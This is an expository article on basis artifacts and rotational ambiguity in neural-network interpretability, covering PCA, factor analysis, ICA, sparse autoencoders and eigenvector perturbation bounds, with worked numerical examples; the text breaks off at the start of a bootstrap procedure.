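# Basis artifacts and rotational ambiguity in interpretability: telling findings from artifacts

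## Bases, subspaces and what each method leaves undetermined

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals. Much of it starts from activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each input token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers often record activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. These vectors can have thousands of entries and are hard to interpret directly, so researchers describe them using a set of directions, such as the individual neurons or the directions along which the activations vary most, and attach a meaning to each one.

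A basis is a set of directions that serves as coordinate axes for a space. Many different bases can describe the same activations equally well. A method has rotational ambiguity when rotating the axes leaves its fit unchanged, so the data do not determine which axes to use. A basis artifact is a reported finding that comes from the choice of axes and not from the network.

### A round cloud with two axes

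The simplest example is a set of 1,000 points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, so no direction is special. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Run on these points, PCA still returns two axes, as it always does in two dimensions.

When the true variance is equal in every direction, sampling noise determines where the principal components point. For example, a sample of 1,000 points might have coordinate variances of 1.03 and 0.98 and a covariance of 0.02, which is typical sampling variation. Its first principal component then lies at about 19 degrees to the horizontal. A second sample from the same cloud might have variances of 0.99 and 1.01 and a covariance of −0.03, which puts its first component at about 126 degrees. Both analyses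 produce a ranked list of components without any warning that the directions are arbitrary.

The danger is greater with real activations, because each point has text attached. A researcher who reads the tokens at the far end of the 19-degree axis may well find something they have in common and may name the axis for it. If the researcher had read the tokens at the far end of the 126-degree axis instead, they might have chosen a different name.

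### The linear algebra

The activations of N tokens form the rows of a matrix X, with the mean of each column subtracted. The covariance matrix is C = X'X/N, where the prime marks a transpose. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, its other entries are their covariances, and the variance along any unit direction v is v'Cv. For example, if C has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the variance is 3 along the first coordinate, 4 along (1, 1)/√2, and 2 along (1, −1)/√2. The last two directions are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C scales without turning, and 4 and 2 are their eigenvalues. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ranked by eigenvalue.

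A subspace is the set of all combinations of some directions, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the floor of a room. So do (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, which are the same pair turned by 45 degrees. A rotation is a matrix R with RR' = I, where I is the identity matrix; statisticians usually count reflections as rotations too. The 45-degree rotation with rows (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2 takes the row vector (2, 0) to (1.41, −1.41).

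Each subspace has infinitely many bases, so subtracting one basis matrix from another can give a large difference even when the subspaces coincide, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spectral Methods for Data Science*. Principal angles avoid this problem. They are the arccosines of the singular values (stretching factors) of U'V, where the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. For the two bases of the floor, every axis of one makes an angle of 45 degrees or more with every axis of the other, yet both singular values are 1 and both principal angles are zero. The principal angles between the floor and a copy tilted by 30 degrees about one of its edges are 0 and 30 degrees.

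Two other methods give much the same answer. The first compares projection matrices. The projection matrix UU' maps any vector to its nearest point in the subspace, and it is the same for every orthonormal basis of that subspace. The second uses Procrustes alignment to rotate one set of vectors as close as possible to another, then measures the remaining distance. Chen and colleagues show that these two distances agree to within a factor of √2 under the usual matrix norms.

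### Why fit alone cannot choose the axes

Most of the methods in this field write the activations as a product, X = ZW. Each row of W is a direction, and each row of Z holds one token's scores on those directions. For any rotation R,

X = ZW = (ZR)(R'W),

because RR' = I sits unseen in the middle. The new scores ZR and the new directions R'W reproduce X exactly as well as the old ones.

For example, let the directions be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let a token score 2 on the first and 0 on the second, which gives the activation (2, 0, 2). After the 45-degree rotation, the directions are (1, 1, 2)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, and the token scores 1.41 and −1.41. The activation is still (2, 0, 2), so no measure of reconstruction error can distinguish the two descriptions, even though the first has one active factor and the second has two, with equal strength and opposite signs.

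The identity also holds for any invertible matrix A and its inverse, so rotations are not the only transformations that leave the fit unchanged. Rotations get special attention because they also preserve a condition that many methods impose, that the scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A method must add a further assumption that rotation breaks to single out a basis.

### Factor analysis

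Psychologists met this problem first, in factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few hidden factors plus noise specific to each variable. If L is the table of loadings, which record how strongly each variable depends on each factor, the model predicts a covariance matrix of LL' plus a diagonal noise term. Replacing L with LR, where R is any rotation, gives the same prediction because LRR'L' = LL', so factor analysis leaves the rotation undetermined. *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024) adds that the model's other assumptions still hold after the rotation, while researchers usually want to give each factor a substantive meaning by looking at which variables load on it.

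In 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well when the factors are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi asking of rotatable factors, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Practitioners interpreted them anyway, mostly using Varimax, which searches for the rotation that maximises the sum of the scores' fourth powers. This favours a few large scores and many near zero. For the token above, the scores (2, 0) give a sum of 16 and (1.41, −1.41) give 8.

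Rotational ambiguity also affects AI research outside interpretability. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks. They extracted eight factors and gave them names such as "Domain QA" and "Grad-level reasoning", based on the benchmarks that load most heavily on each. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as order and sign. They state that the loadings are identifiable only up to rotation, so the names apply to one choice of axes. A benchmark's communality, the share of its variance that all the factors jointly explain, does not depend on that choice. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns loadings of (0.8, 0) into (0.57, −0.57), but the communality remains 0.64. *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian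 matrix sampling with matching* (2021) similarly notes that the ambiguity does not harm covariance estimates but prevents any interpretation of which variables group together on a factor.

### Principal component analysis

PCA also requires the axes to be orthogonal and the scores along them to be uncorrelated, and it ranks the axes by variance. When the eigenvalues differ, these requirements fix everything except the sign of each axis, since v and −v describe the same line. For example, rotating uncorrelated scores with variances 4 and 2 by 45 degrees makes both variances 3 and introduces a covariance of −1, so the rotated axes no longer meet the requirements.

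When eigenvalues are equal, requiring uncorrelated scores no longer determines their axes. Two uncorrelated scores that both have variance 3 stay uncorrelated under every rotation. With eigenvalues 5, 2 and 2, the data determine the first axis up to sign and the plane of the other two, but not the axes within that plane. Exact ties almost never occur in a finite sample, so software never reports a free rotation. Whether two unequal eigenvalues count as distinct depends on the size of the eigengap, the difference between an eigenvalue and its nearest neighbour, relative to the noise.

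Even an axis that PCA fixes firmly may not be a natural unit of the data, because PCA chooses axes by variance. Rohe and Zeng ran PCA on 300,000 New York Times articles, recording which of 102,660 words each contained. When they plotted one leading component against another, the points formed streaks running out from the origin at odd angles to the axes. A streak is a set of articles that score high on one particular combination of components and near zero on others, which is what one would hope a topic looks like. A Varimax rotation aligned the axes with the streaks without changing the subspace or the reconstruction.

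Reconstruction error in PCA depends only on the subspace that the top k components span. The best approximation of an activation by these components is its projection onto their span, and rotating the components within that span leaves the projection matrix unchanged. As *Position* (2025) notes, PCA also minimises the reconstruction loss of a linear autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input through a hidden layer using a linear encoder and decoder. Such an autoencoder can find the principal subspace, but its loss does not depend on whether its hidden units line up with the principal components or any other axes within that subspace.

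### Independent component analysis

Factor analysis and PCA both work from the covariance matrix, which records only pairwise, second-order relations. Independent component analysis (ICA) models the data as X = AZ plus a constant, where X is now a single observed vector, A is the mixing matrix, and the entries of Z are hidden sources assumed to be mutually independent. Independence is a much stronger condition than lack of correlation, and it is usually enough to determine the axes.

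Two independent sources spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, so PCA cannot distinguish the diamond from the square. But they are no longer independent, because a point at the right-hand corner of the diamond must have a vertical coordinate close to zero, while a point in the middle can have almost any. An algorithm that searches for independent coordinates will rotate the diamond back into a square.

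This fails when the sources are Gaussian. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is round and its coordinates are independent in every orientation. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows that for any rotation Q, the vector QZ has the same distribution as Z. Since AZ = (AQ')(QZ), A and AQ' give the data the same distribution, and more samples would not help to tell them apart. By Maxwell's theorem, which Rohe and Zeng use to explain Varimax, the Gaussian is the only exception, because no other distribution of independent variables stays the same under every rotation.

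*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) states that, with as many sources as dimensions and an invertible A, ICA recovers A up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a single Gaussian source creates no rotational ambiguity because there is no second Gaussian source to rotate it with. Forré proves that any column whose direction differs between two valid solutions must belong to a Gaussian source, so if two of five sources are Gaussian, the directions of the other three are still determined.

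The order and scale of the sources, including their sign, are always undetermined. Sources stay independent if they are reordered, or if one is doubled and its column in the mixing matrix is halved.

One classical criterion for finding the right rotation in practice is excess kurtosis, a fourth-power statistic that is zero for a Gaussian. Forré shows that for independent sources of unit variance, the kurtosis along a unit direction w is the sum of each source's kurtosis weighted by the fourth power of its entry in w. Two Laplace-distributed sources, which are sharply peaked and each have kurtosis 3, give 3 along either true axis and 1.5 along the diagonal between them, so an algorithm can find the axes by increasing kurtosis. Two Gaussians give 0 in every direction, so kurtosis can't distinguish one rotation from another. Some non-Gaussian variables also have zero kurtosis, such as one that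 takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, but the identifiability theorem still covers this variable.

This partly justifies factor rotation. Anderson and Rubin's theorem assumes Gaussian factors, but Rohe and Zeng prove that if the factors are independent and have kurtosis above the Gaussian value, PCA followed by Varimax estimates the factors themselves. They also show that any variable equal to zero more than five-sixths of the time meets the kurtosis condition, so sparsity can supply the information that a covariance matrix lacks.

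The sources inside a network may not be independent. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies the ICA theorem to concepts in a network's embeddings, where the guarantee depends on the concepts varying independently. Concepts in ordinary text are often correlated. For example, legal vocabulary and formal tone tend to occur together.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the demand for independence and asks that each activation use few directions. It also allows many more directions than the space has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the standard form, which for an activation x is

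z = σ(Ex + b),  x̂ = Dz + c.

The encoder matrix E and the bias b produce a code z, and the nonlinearity σ sets most of its entries to zero. The decoder matrix D and the offset c turn the code back into an approximation x̂ of the activation x. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ while a sparsity rule keeps the number of active entries low. A feature is one entry of the learned dictionary, with its decoder direction (a column of D, normally of length 1) and its activation on each input.

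Suppose a dictionary has three directions in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same three directions. For the activation (1.2, 1.6), the encoder's raw outputs are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The next step depends on the sparsity rule.

- A TopK rule with K = 1 keeps only the largest output. The code is (0, 0, 2) and the reconstruction is exact.
- A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, keeps all three if the bias is zero, and the reconstruction is then twice too large. A bias of −1.6 silences the first two features, but it also cuts the third to 0.4. ReLU autoencoders usually train with an L1 penalty on the sum of the code's entries, which pushes magnitudes down in a similar way.
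- A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8 passes an output unchanged if it exceeds the threshold and otherwise returns zero, so it gives (0, 0, 2) again.

The code (1.2, 1.6, 0) would also have rebuilt the activation exactly. With more directions than dimensions, even a fixed dictionary allows many codes for the same activation, and the sparsity rule selects the code with one active entry over the code with two. If real activations lie along streaks, the rule also favors a dictionary aligned with the streaks, which needs one active entry per activation, over a rotated dictionary, which needs several.

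Dictionary learning always leaves the order of the entries undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds scale, since one can lengthen a decoder column and shrink its code to match, and warns against assuming that an SAE reveals a unique feature basis. Constraining the columns to unit length fixes the scale. The sign is also undetermined in classical sparse coding, where codes may be negative, but it is fixed in most SAEs because a ReLU code cannot be negative.

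All of that assumes that the data really are sparse in some dictionary and that training finds it. No theorem guarantees this for an arbitrary set of activations, and the conditions under which a dictionary is unique are strict enough to need separate treatment. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims about features on six levels, and place "some decoder can read this value accurately" one level below "these are the directions that generated the data". Good reconstruction can support the first claim without supporting the second. They also caution against treating the size of a dictionary as a count of the model's features, as with the 16 million entries of an SAE trained on GPT-4's activations.

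The round cloud is an extreme case. If we train an SAE on it and then rotate the encoder and decoder together, the expected loss does not change under any of the three sparsity rules, because the cloud looks the same from every direction. Training still produces a specific dictionary, but its orientation comes from the random starting weights and chance variation in the sample.

| Method | What selects the axes | What stays open |
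|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Fit to the covariance matrix | Any rotation |
| PCA | Right angles, uncorrelated scores, ranking by variance | Signs if eigenvalues are distinct; any rotation within a group of equal eigenvalues |
| ICA, with as many sources as dimensions | Independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian | Order and scale, including sign |
| Sparse dictionary | Few active entries per activation | Order and sign under suitable conditions; possibly much more without them |

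### Claims about axes, subspaces and geometry

Whether this ambiguity affects a finding depends on what the finding is about. In the benchmark study, "the eighth factor is graduate-level reasoning" is a claim about an axis, so it requires that particular direction to be special. "Eight dimensions capture most of what these benchmarks share" is a claim about a subspace, and its truth doesn't depend on which basis of the subspace is used. "These two benchmarks have nearly parallel loadings" is a claim about geometry, meaning distances and angles.

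Claims that depend on the choice of rotation can often be restated so that they don't. Maimon and colleagues observe that two question-answering benchmarks, GPQA and TriviaQA, fall on different factors, and infer that the two require different skills. That observation depends on the rotation, but the angle between the benchmarks' loading vectors doesn't. If the angle is wide, it supports the same inference without reference to named factors.

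Neuroscientists have argued over the same distinction for longer. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) shows that the tuning of individual neurons (which stimuli each responds to) determines the distances between the population's response patterns. Many different sets of tuned neurons produce the same distances, so one cannot recover the neuron axes from the distances alone.

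The table below pairs quantities that survive a rotation of the axes within a subspace with close relatives that do not.

| Unchanged by rotation | Changed by rotation |
|---|---|
| Total variance in the subspace | Variance along one axis |
| Projection of an activation onto the subspace | Its individual coordinates |
| Length of a vector | Number of its nonzero coordinates, and their L1 sum |
| Distance or angle between two activations | Which coordinate separates them |
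| Communality of a variable | Its loading on one factor |
| Accuracy of a least-squares prediction from all the axes | Correlation with a single axis |
| Principal angles between two subspaces | Angle between the first axis of one and the first axis of the other |

Rotating the axes of a subspace can change how strongly a label correlates with each axis, but not how well a linear regression on all the axes predicts the label. For example, suppose two uncorrelated scores have equal variance and a label equals their sum. The label correlates at 0.71 with each axis, so a researcher might report that both dimensions partly encode it. After a 45-degree rotation, the label correlates perfectly with one axis and not at all with the other, which looks like a dedicated direction. A regression on both axes predicts the label perfectly in either case.

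The left-hand column assumes that the activations stay fixed and only the axes within the subspace rotate. When a researcher compares two separately trained networks, whole activation spaces may differ by a rotation, so the subspaces move too and only the geometry inside them remains comparable. The column also covers only rotations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts transformations by what they preserve. Rotations preserve distances and angles. Adding a constant vector preserves distances but can change angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but after adding 10 to every entry they are about 5 degrees apart. A cosine similarity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researcher subtracted the mean. Stretching one axis changes both distances and angles, so geometry computed from ICA scores depends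 on the arbitrary scale of the sources.

A researcher could require claims to hold under every invertible linear map, since a following linear layer could undo any such map. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for requiring only that they hold under rotations. The broader requirement fails when a layer has more dimensions than the researcher has examples, because all full-rank representations then count as equivalent, as Klabunde and colleagues note.

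### Structure created and structure hidden

This ambiguity leads to two opposite errors. The first is to mistake an effect of the chosen axes for real structure. The plainest example is naming the components of a round cloud, and Shi and colleagues give a subtler one. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features at right angles, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. A researcher who examines the neurons one at a time might conclude that the network has packed overlapping features into too few dimensions. But the features are still at right angles and overlap only in the chosen coordinates.

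The second error is to miss structure by using a method that ignores the axes. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings built so that each axis runs between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Treating two such embeddings as equivalent up to rotation discards the axes that made them readable. Many standard tools ignore rotations by design. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) lists four popular measures of similarity between networks, including centered kernel alignment and Procrustes distance, that do not change when the activation space is rotated. They would give the same score whether two networks' neurons matched one for one or a rotation had mixed one network's neurons together.

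*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports a simulation that applied small rotations to the native axes of artificial data, ran two decompositions, and corrected the results for the known rotation. The components from principal component analysis (PCA) were unchanged, but those from non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds data from parts that can only add, were different. A researcher using PCA alone could not have told that the original axes differed from the rotated ones.

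Reporting only what survives rotation guards against the first error but therefore makes the second more likely. Which risk is worse depends on whether the network treats some axes as special. A purely linear network has no way to do so. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains that if the output of one linear layer is rotated and the next layer undoes the rotation, the network computes the same function. A ReLU between the layers prevents this. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, −1.41), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later rotation can recover the 1.

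## Testing whether principal components are separately determined

Sample eigenvalues are almost never exactly equal, so a researcher has to judge whether the gap between neighboring eigenvalues is large enough, relative to the sampling error, to separate the components. When two eigenvalues are close, a small error in the covariance matrix can rotate the corresponding axes far within the plane they span, while the plane itself hardly moves.

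Suppose the true covariance matrix of some activations has eigenvalues 10, 5.0, 4.8 and 1. A researcher estimates it from n = 500 independent tokens and wants to interpret the second component.

### How a small error turns two axes

Take just the second and third components, and use them as coordinates. The true variances are a = 5.0 and b = 4.8, and the true covariance is zero. In the sample, an error e appears off the diagonal, so the matrix has rows (a, e) and (e, b). Now turn the axes by an angle t, so that they point along (cos t, sin t) and (−sin t, cos t). The covariance between the scores on the turned axes is

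e cos 2t − ½(a − b) sin 2t.

PCA requires uncorrelated scores, so it chooses the angle that makes this zero:

tan 2t = 2e/(a − b).

An error of 0.1 is about 2% of either variance. With a gap of 0.2, this error gives tan 2t = 1, so the axes turn by 22.5 degrees. With a gap of 3.8, the same error turns them by about 1.5 degrees.

Reducing the error does not make the leading axis more accurate if the gap between the variances shrinks in proportion. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the true variances are 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and the sample matrix has rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). The leading axis of the sample matrix is exactly 45 degrees from the true one, however small ε is.

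The error also widens the gap between the sample eigenvalues to √((a − b)² + 4e²), which here is 0.28 instead of 0.2. An off-diagonal error always widens this gap, so nearly tied components tend to look better separated in a sample than they are.

### How far sampling noise turns them

For Gaussian data, the off-diagonal entry between components i and j has a standard deviation of √(λᵢλⱼ/n). When the angle is small, t is roughly e/(λᵢ − λⱼ), so its variance is

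λᵢλⱼ / (n(λᵢ − λⱼ)²).

Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, derive this formula for climate data, where principal components are called empirical orthogonal functions. They stress that it holds only when the resulting standard deviation is well below one radian. The formula gives the following values for the example.

| Pair of eigenvalues | Gap | Standard deviation of the turn between their axes |
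|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.6° |
| 10 and 4.8 | 5.2 | 3.4° |
| 10 and 1 | 9.0 | 0.9° |
| 5.0 and 4.8 | 0.2 | 63° by the formula, which no longer applies |
| 5.0 and 1 | 4.0 | 1.4° |
| 4.8 and 1 | 3.8 | 1.5° |

The 63-degree figure shows that 500 tokens are too few to determine the second and third axes, though it is not usable as an error bar. A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. The difference between the two sample variances has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so it is negative in about a third of samples. In those samples, the axis PCA ranks second is closer to the true third axis than to the true second.

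The plane containing the second and third axes is better determined than the axes themselves. It can tilt only towards the first or fourth axis, and the four relevant angles have standard deviations between 1.4 and 3.6 degrees. Their root sum of squares is about 5 degrees. To estimate the second axis itself to 5 degrees, the researcher would need about 79,000 independent tokens.

Errors from several neighbours add up. Quadrelli and colleagues show that the expected correlation between a sample component and the true one is roughly 1 minus half the sum of the squared standard deviations (in radians). In the worked example, this gives a correlation of 0.996 for the first component, which corresponds to an error of about 5 degrees.

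Their weather data show how much a larger error can affect the interpretation of a component. They used the equivalent of about 150 independent winter months to estimate the leading pattern of sea-level air pressure and the leading pattern of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, several kilometres up. They then drew two perturbed versions of each pattern to show typical sampling variation. Both upper-level versions still correlated at 0.94 with the unperturbed pattern, but over the Atlantic one showed features stretched from east to west and the other looked like a wave. The sea-level versions, with a correlation of 0.98, were nearly identical there. Estimating the upper-level pattern as accurately as the sea-level one would take about three times as many months.

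All of these formulas count independent observations, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent. For a series whose neighbouring values correlate at r, Quadrelli and colleagues use an effective sample size of

n* = n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²).

If activations at adjacent tokens correlate at 0.7, then 500 consecutive tokens are equivalent to about 171 independent ones, and every standard deviation in the table grows by a factor of 1.7. For language, even 171 may be too high, because the formula uses only the correlation between immediate neighbours, and a document's topic and style can persist for thousands of tokens. A component that mostly separates legal documents from recipes has an effective sample size closer to the number of documents.

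The formulas also assume Gaussian data. Heavy-tailed activations, in which a few tokens have very large values, usually make the errors bigger.

### Bounds that hold for any error

The angle formula describes typical sampling noise. A complementary result from 1970, the Davis–Kahan theorem, limits how far the axes can turn under any error at all. Let Σ be the true covariance matrix, let Σ̂ be the sample version, and let E = Σ̂ − Σ. The norm ‖E‖ is the largest error in the variance along any unit direction. Take a block of consecutive eigenvalues of Σ, and let δ be the smallest distance between the range that the block covers and any sample eigenvalue outside the block. Then every principal angle θ between the true and sample subspaces satisfies

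sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ.

The distance δ mixes true eigenvalues with sample ones, which makes the condition awkward to check in a proof. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, remove the sample eigenvalues at the cost of a factor of 2. If g is the distance from a true eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour, then the angle between the true and sample eigenvectors satisfies

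sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/g.

For a block of d eigenvalues, g becomes the distance from the block to the nearest eigenvalue outside it, and the bound is

√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_d) ≤ 2√d ‖E‖/g.

Gaps inside the block do not appear in this bound, so the block may even contain exact ties.

The proof for one vector takes only a few lines. Let v be the true eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, and let v̂ be the sample eigenvector with eigenvalue λ̂. Since (Σ + E)v̂ = λ̂v̂,

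(Σ − λI)v̂ = (λ̂ − λ)v̂ − Ev̂.

The right-hand side has length at most 2‖E‖. The term Ev̂ contributes at most ‖E‖ by definition. The other term also contributes at most ‖E‖, because no eigenvalue moves by more than that, by Weyl's inequality. On the left-hand side, the matrix Σ − λI sends the part of v̂ along v to zero. The rest of v̂ has length sin θ, and the matrix multiplies that length by at least g, because every other eigenvalue is at least g away from λ. So g sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖. The proof for a block follows the same steps with matrices, and the √d comes from adding the errors of d vectors.

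In the worked example, suppose ‖E‖ = 0.3. For the second axis, g = 0.2, so the bound on the sine is 2 × 0.3/0.2 = 3, which is useless because no sine exceeds 1. For the plane of the second and third axes, the nearest other eigenvalue is 3.8 away, so the bound is 2√2 × 0.3/3.8, or about 0.22. The largest principal angle is therefore at most 13 degrees.

An error norm of 0.3 is too low for a typical sample of 500 tokens. The variance along the first component alone has a standard error of 0.63, and a typical error norm for Gaussian data would be nearer 0.8. At 0.8, the bound for the plane rises to about 0.6, which allows an angle of 37 degrees, although the angle formula puts the usual error at about 5 degrees. The bound is much looser because it covers the worst possible error, while most of the error in this example is in the variance of the first component, which does not tilt the plane.

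A bound above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the axes have moved. If the error adds 0.3 to the variance in every direction, ‖E‖ is 0.3 and the bound for the second axis is still 3, yet no axis turns. A small gap only means that the bound no longer guarantees the axes stay near their original directions. To argue that a particular axis is undetermined, a researcher needs the angle formula or, better, a comparison between independent samples.

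The bound can't be improved much in general, though. Yu and colleagues take true variances of 3 and 1 and rotate the whole matrix by a small angle whose sine is ε. The error norm is then 2ε, and the bound on the sine is also 2ε, twice its true value.

#### Singular vectors

Researchers sometimes run PCA on a matrix whose rows are estimates, such as the mean activation for each of 50 concepts. Both the matrix and its covariance then contain estimation error, so the natural tool is the singular value decomposition of the matrix. The right singular vectors are directions in activation space, and the left singular vectors give the concepts' scores on those directions, up to scale.

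Wedin extended the Davis–Kahan theorem to singular subspaces in 1972, and Chen and colleagues give a convenient form of the result. Let g be the gap between the r-th singular value and the next, and let ‖E‖ be the norm of the error. If ‖E‖ is below about 0.29g, the Procrustes distance between the true and estimated subspaces is at most 2‖E‖/g, for both the left and the right singular vectors.

If the singular values are 12, 11 and 4 and the error norm is 1, the first direction alone has a gap of 1, which is too small for the condition to hold. The first two directions together have a gap of 7, and the bound on their distance is 0.29, which keeps the largest principal angle below 17 degrees. Yu and colleagues also prove a version that requires a gap only between the true singular values and uses the differences between their squares.

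### What the moderate-gap result adds

The classical bounds are demanding when someone wants a precise answer. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem Under a Moderate Gap Condition*, point out that getting the standard bound down to 0.01 requires a gap of about 157 times the error norm. They prove a bound for gaps only a few times larger than the error. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue in a leading block, let g be the gap below it, and let σ be the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If 4‖E‖ ≤ g ≤ λ/4, the sine of the largest principal angle is at most

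24 [ (‖E‖/λ) log(6σ/g) + r²x/g ].

Here r is the number of eigenvalues above λ/2, and x is the largest value of |u'Ew| for any two of the corresponding eigenvectors u and w.

The classical bound divides the full error norm by the gap. The new bound gains by replacing that norm with x, which measures only the error among the leading directions. Random noise spread over many dimensions has a large norm but little effect on any particular pair of directions. For a p-by-p symmetric matrix of independent noise with unit variance, ‖E‖ is about 2√p, while u'Ew grows no faster than log p. The full norm still appears in the first term of the new bound, but divided by the eigenvalue instead of the gap. The result therefore helps most with large eigenvalues that lie fairly close together in a high-dimensional space. Because the bound has a constant of 24 in front, it improves on the classical one only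 in large problems.

The theorem doesn't apply to the second axis in the worked example, because an error norm of 0.3 would require a gap of at least 1.2, and the gap is 0.2. The other gaps exceed the theorem's upper limit, so the classical bounds suit them better.

The gap can be smaller still under stronger assumptions about the noise. *Matrix Perturbation* (Bhardwaj and Vu, 2023) describes an earlier theorem by O'Rourke, Vu and Wang for low-rank data with independent random noise in every entry. For a p × p data matrix with entries of ordinary size and standard Gaussian noise, a gap slightly above √(log p) is enough to recover the leading direction, whereas Davis–Kahan requires a gap above √p.

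The sampling error of a covariance matrix doesn't fit that description, because it is not independent noise of equal size. Its entries have standard deviations of √(λᵢλⱼ/n), so they are largest among the leading components, where x takes its value. The angle formula uses only the entry that mixes the second and third axes and makes no allowance for a worst case, yet by that formula the two axes are still undetermined at n = 500.

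### Grouping close eigenvalues

The usual first check is a rule of thumb that North and colleagues published in 1982 for climate data. The standard error of an eigenvalue is about

λ√(2/n).

Under the rule, neighbouring eigenvalues form a group if their error bars overlap. In the worked example, the eigenvalues with their error bars are 10 ± 0.63, 5.0 ± 0.32, 4.8 ± 0.30 and 1 ± 0.06, so only the middle two overlap. Gille adds in *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions* that components with nearly equal variance are not meaningless, but that researchers should treat them as a coupled pair.

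Bars of one standard error are too lenient. When two eigenvalues only just pass, the angle between the sample and true axes has a standard deviation of about 20 degrees. Researchers also have to draw the bars around the sample eigenvalues, which sampling noise pushes apart. With Gaussian data and two exactly equal true eigenvalues, the one-standard-error bars fail to overlap in about 37% of samples, and collecting more data does not lower that rate. For the 5.0 and 4.8 pair at n = 500, the rate is about 40%. With bars of two standard errors, the rate for an exact tie falls to about 2%.

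Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, derive a stricter rule from model selection. They compare a Gaussian model in which two neighbouring eigenvalues differ with one in which they are equal. The equal model has two fewer parameters, since it needs one variance instead of two and no angle to place the axes within the plane. The Bayesian information criterion, which trades fit against the number of parameters, prefers the equal model when

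n log(m²/(l₁l₂)) < 2 log n,

where l₁ and l₂ are the sample eigenvalues and m is their mean. A typical sample of 500 tokens might turn 5.0 and 4.8 into 5.25 and 4.60, whose one-standard-error bars just fail to overlap. The left-hand side is then about 2.2 and the right-hand side 12.4, so the criterion groups them comfortably.

The rule amounts to a threshold on the relative gap, (l₁ − l₂)/l₁, that depends on n but not on the number of dimensions. The threshold is 27% at n = 500 and 21% at n = 1,000. By comparison, error bars of one standard error stop overlapping at a gap of 8.6% when n = 1,000. The true relative gap in the example is 4%, which would exceed the threshold only with about 52,000 samples.

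A threshold this high can rule out axes that many researchers would accept. At n = 1,000, two true eigenvalues with a relative gap of 21% have axes that turn by only about 8 degrees. Szwagier and Pennec acknowledge that the criterion tends to choose models with too few parameters, and the other criteria they tried gave thresholds of roughly 10% to 20%. Pairs with gaps between 8.6% and 21% are therefore uncertain at that sample size, and it makes sense to settle them by comparing independent halves of the data.

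Szwagier and Pennec applied their rule to a range of classical datasets with between 10 and 10,000 samples per dimension, and all but one had at least one pair of neighbouring eigenvalues below the threshold. Some of these pairs were among the largest eigenvalues, whose components people usually interpret. Szwagier and Pennec also built a synthetic dataset of 500 images from wave patterns on a square. The square's symmetry gives some patterns exactly equal variance, and PCA returned mixtures of them, most visibly for components 5 and 6 and components 7 and 8. More data will not separate the axes when a tie comes from a symmetry like this.

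Pairwise grouping works badly when the spectrum decays smoothly. If each eigenvalue is 5% smaller than the one before, every adjacent pair falls under the threshold at n = 1,000, and linking the pairs in a chain would put the whole spectrum into one group. Yet the twentieth eigenvalue is only 38% of the first, so those two directions are easy to tell apart. Szwagier and Pennec address this by clustering the eigenvalues hierarchically and choosing among the resulting groupings with the same criterion. The group boundaries are still somewhat arbitrary. It is more informative to report how stable the span of the top k components is for several values of k.

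### Resampling and principal angles

The formulas assume Gaussian, independent data, so a researcher should also measure stability directly. The bootstrap does this by drawing a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, and repeating the analysis. The following procedure is reasonable for principal components.

1. Estimate the effective number of tokens and plot the eigenvalues with bars of two standard errors.
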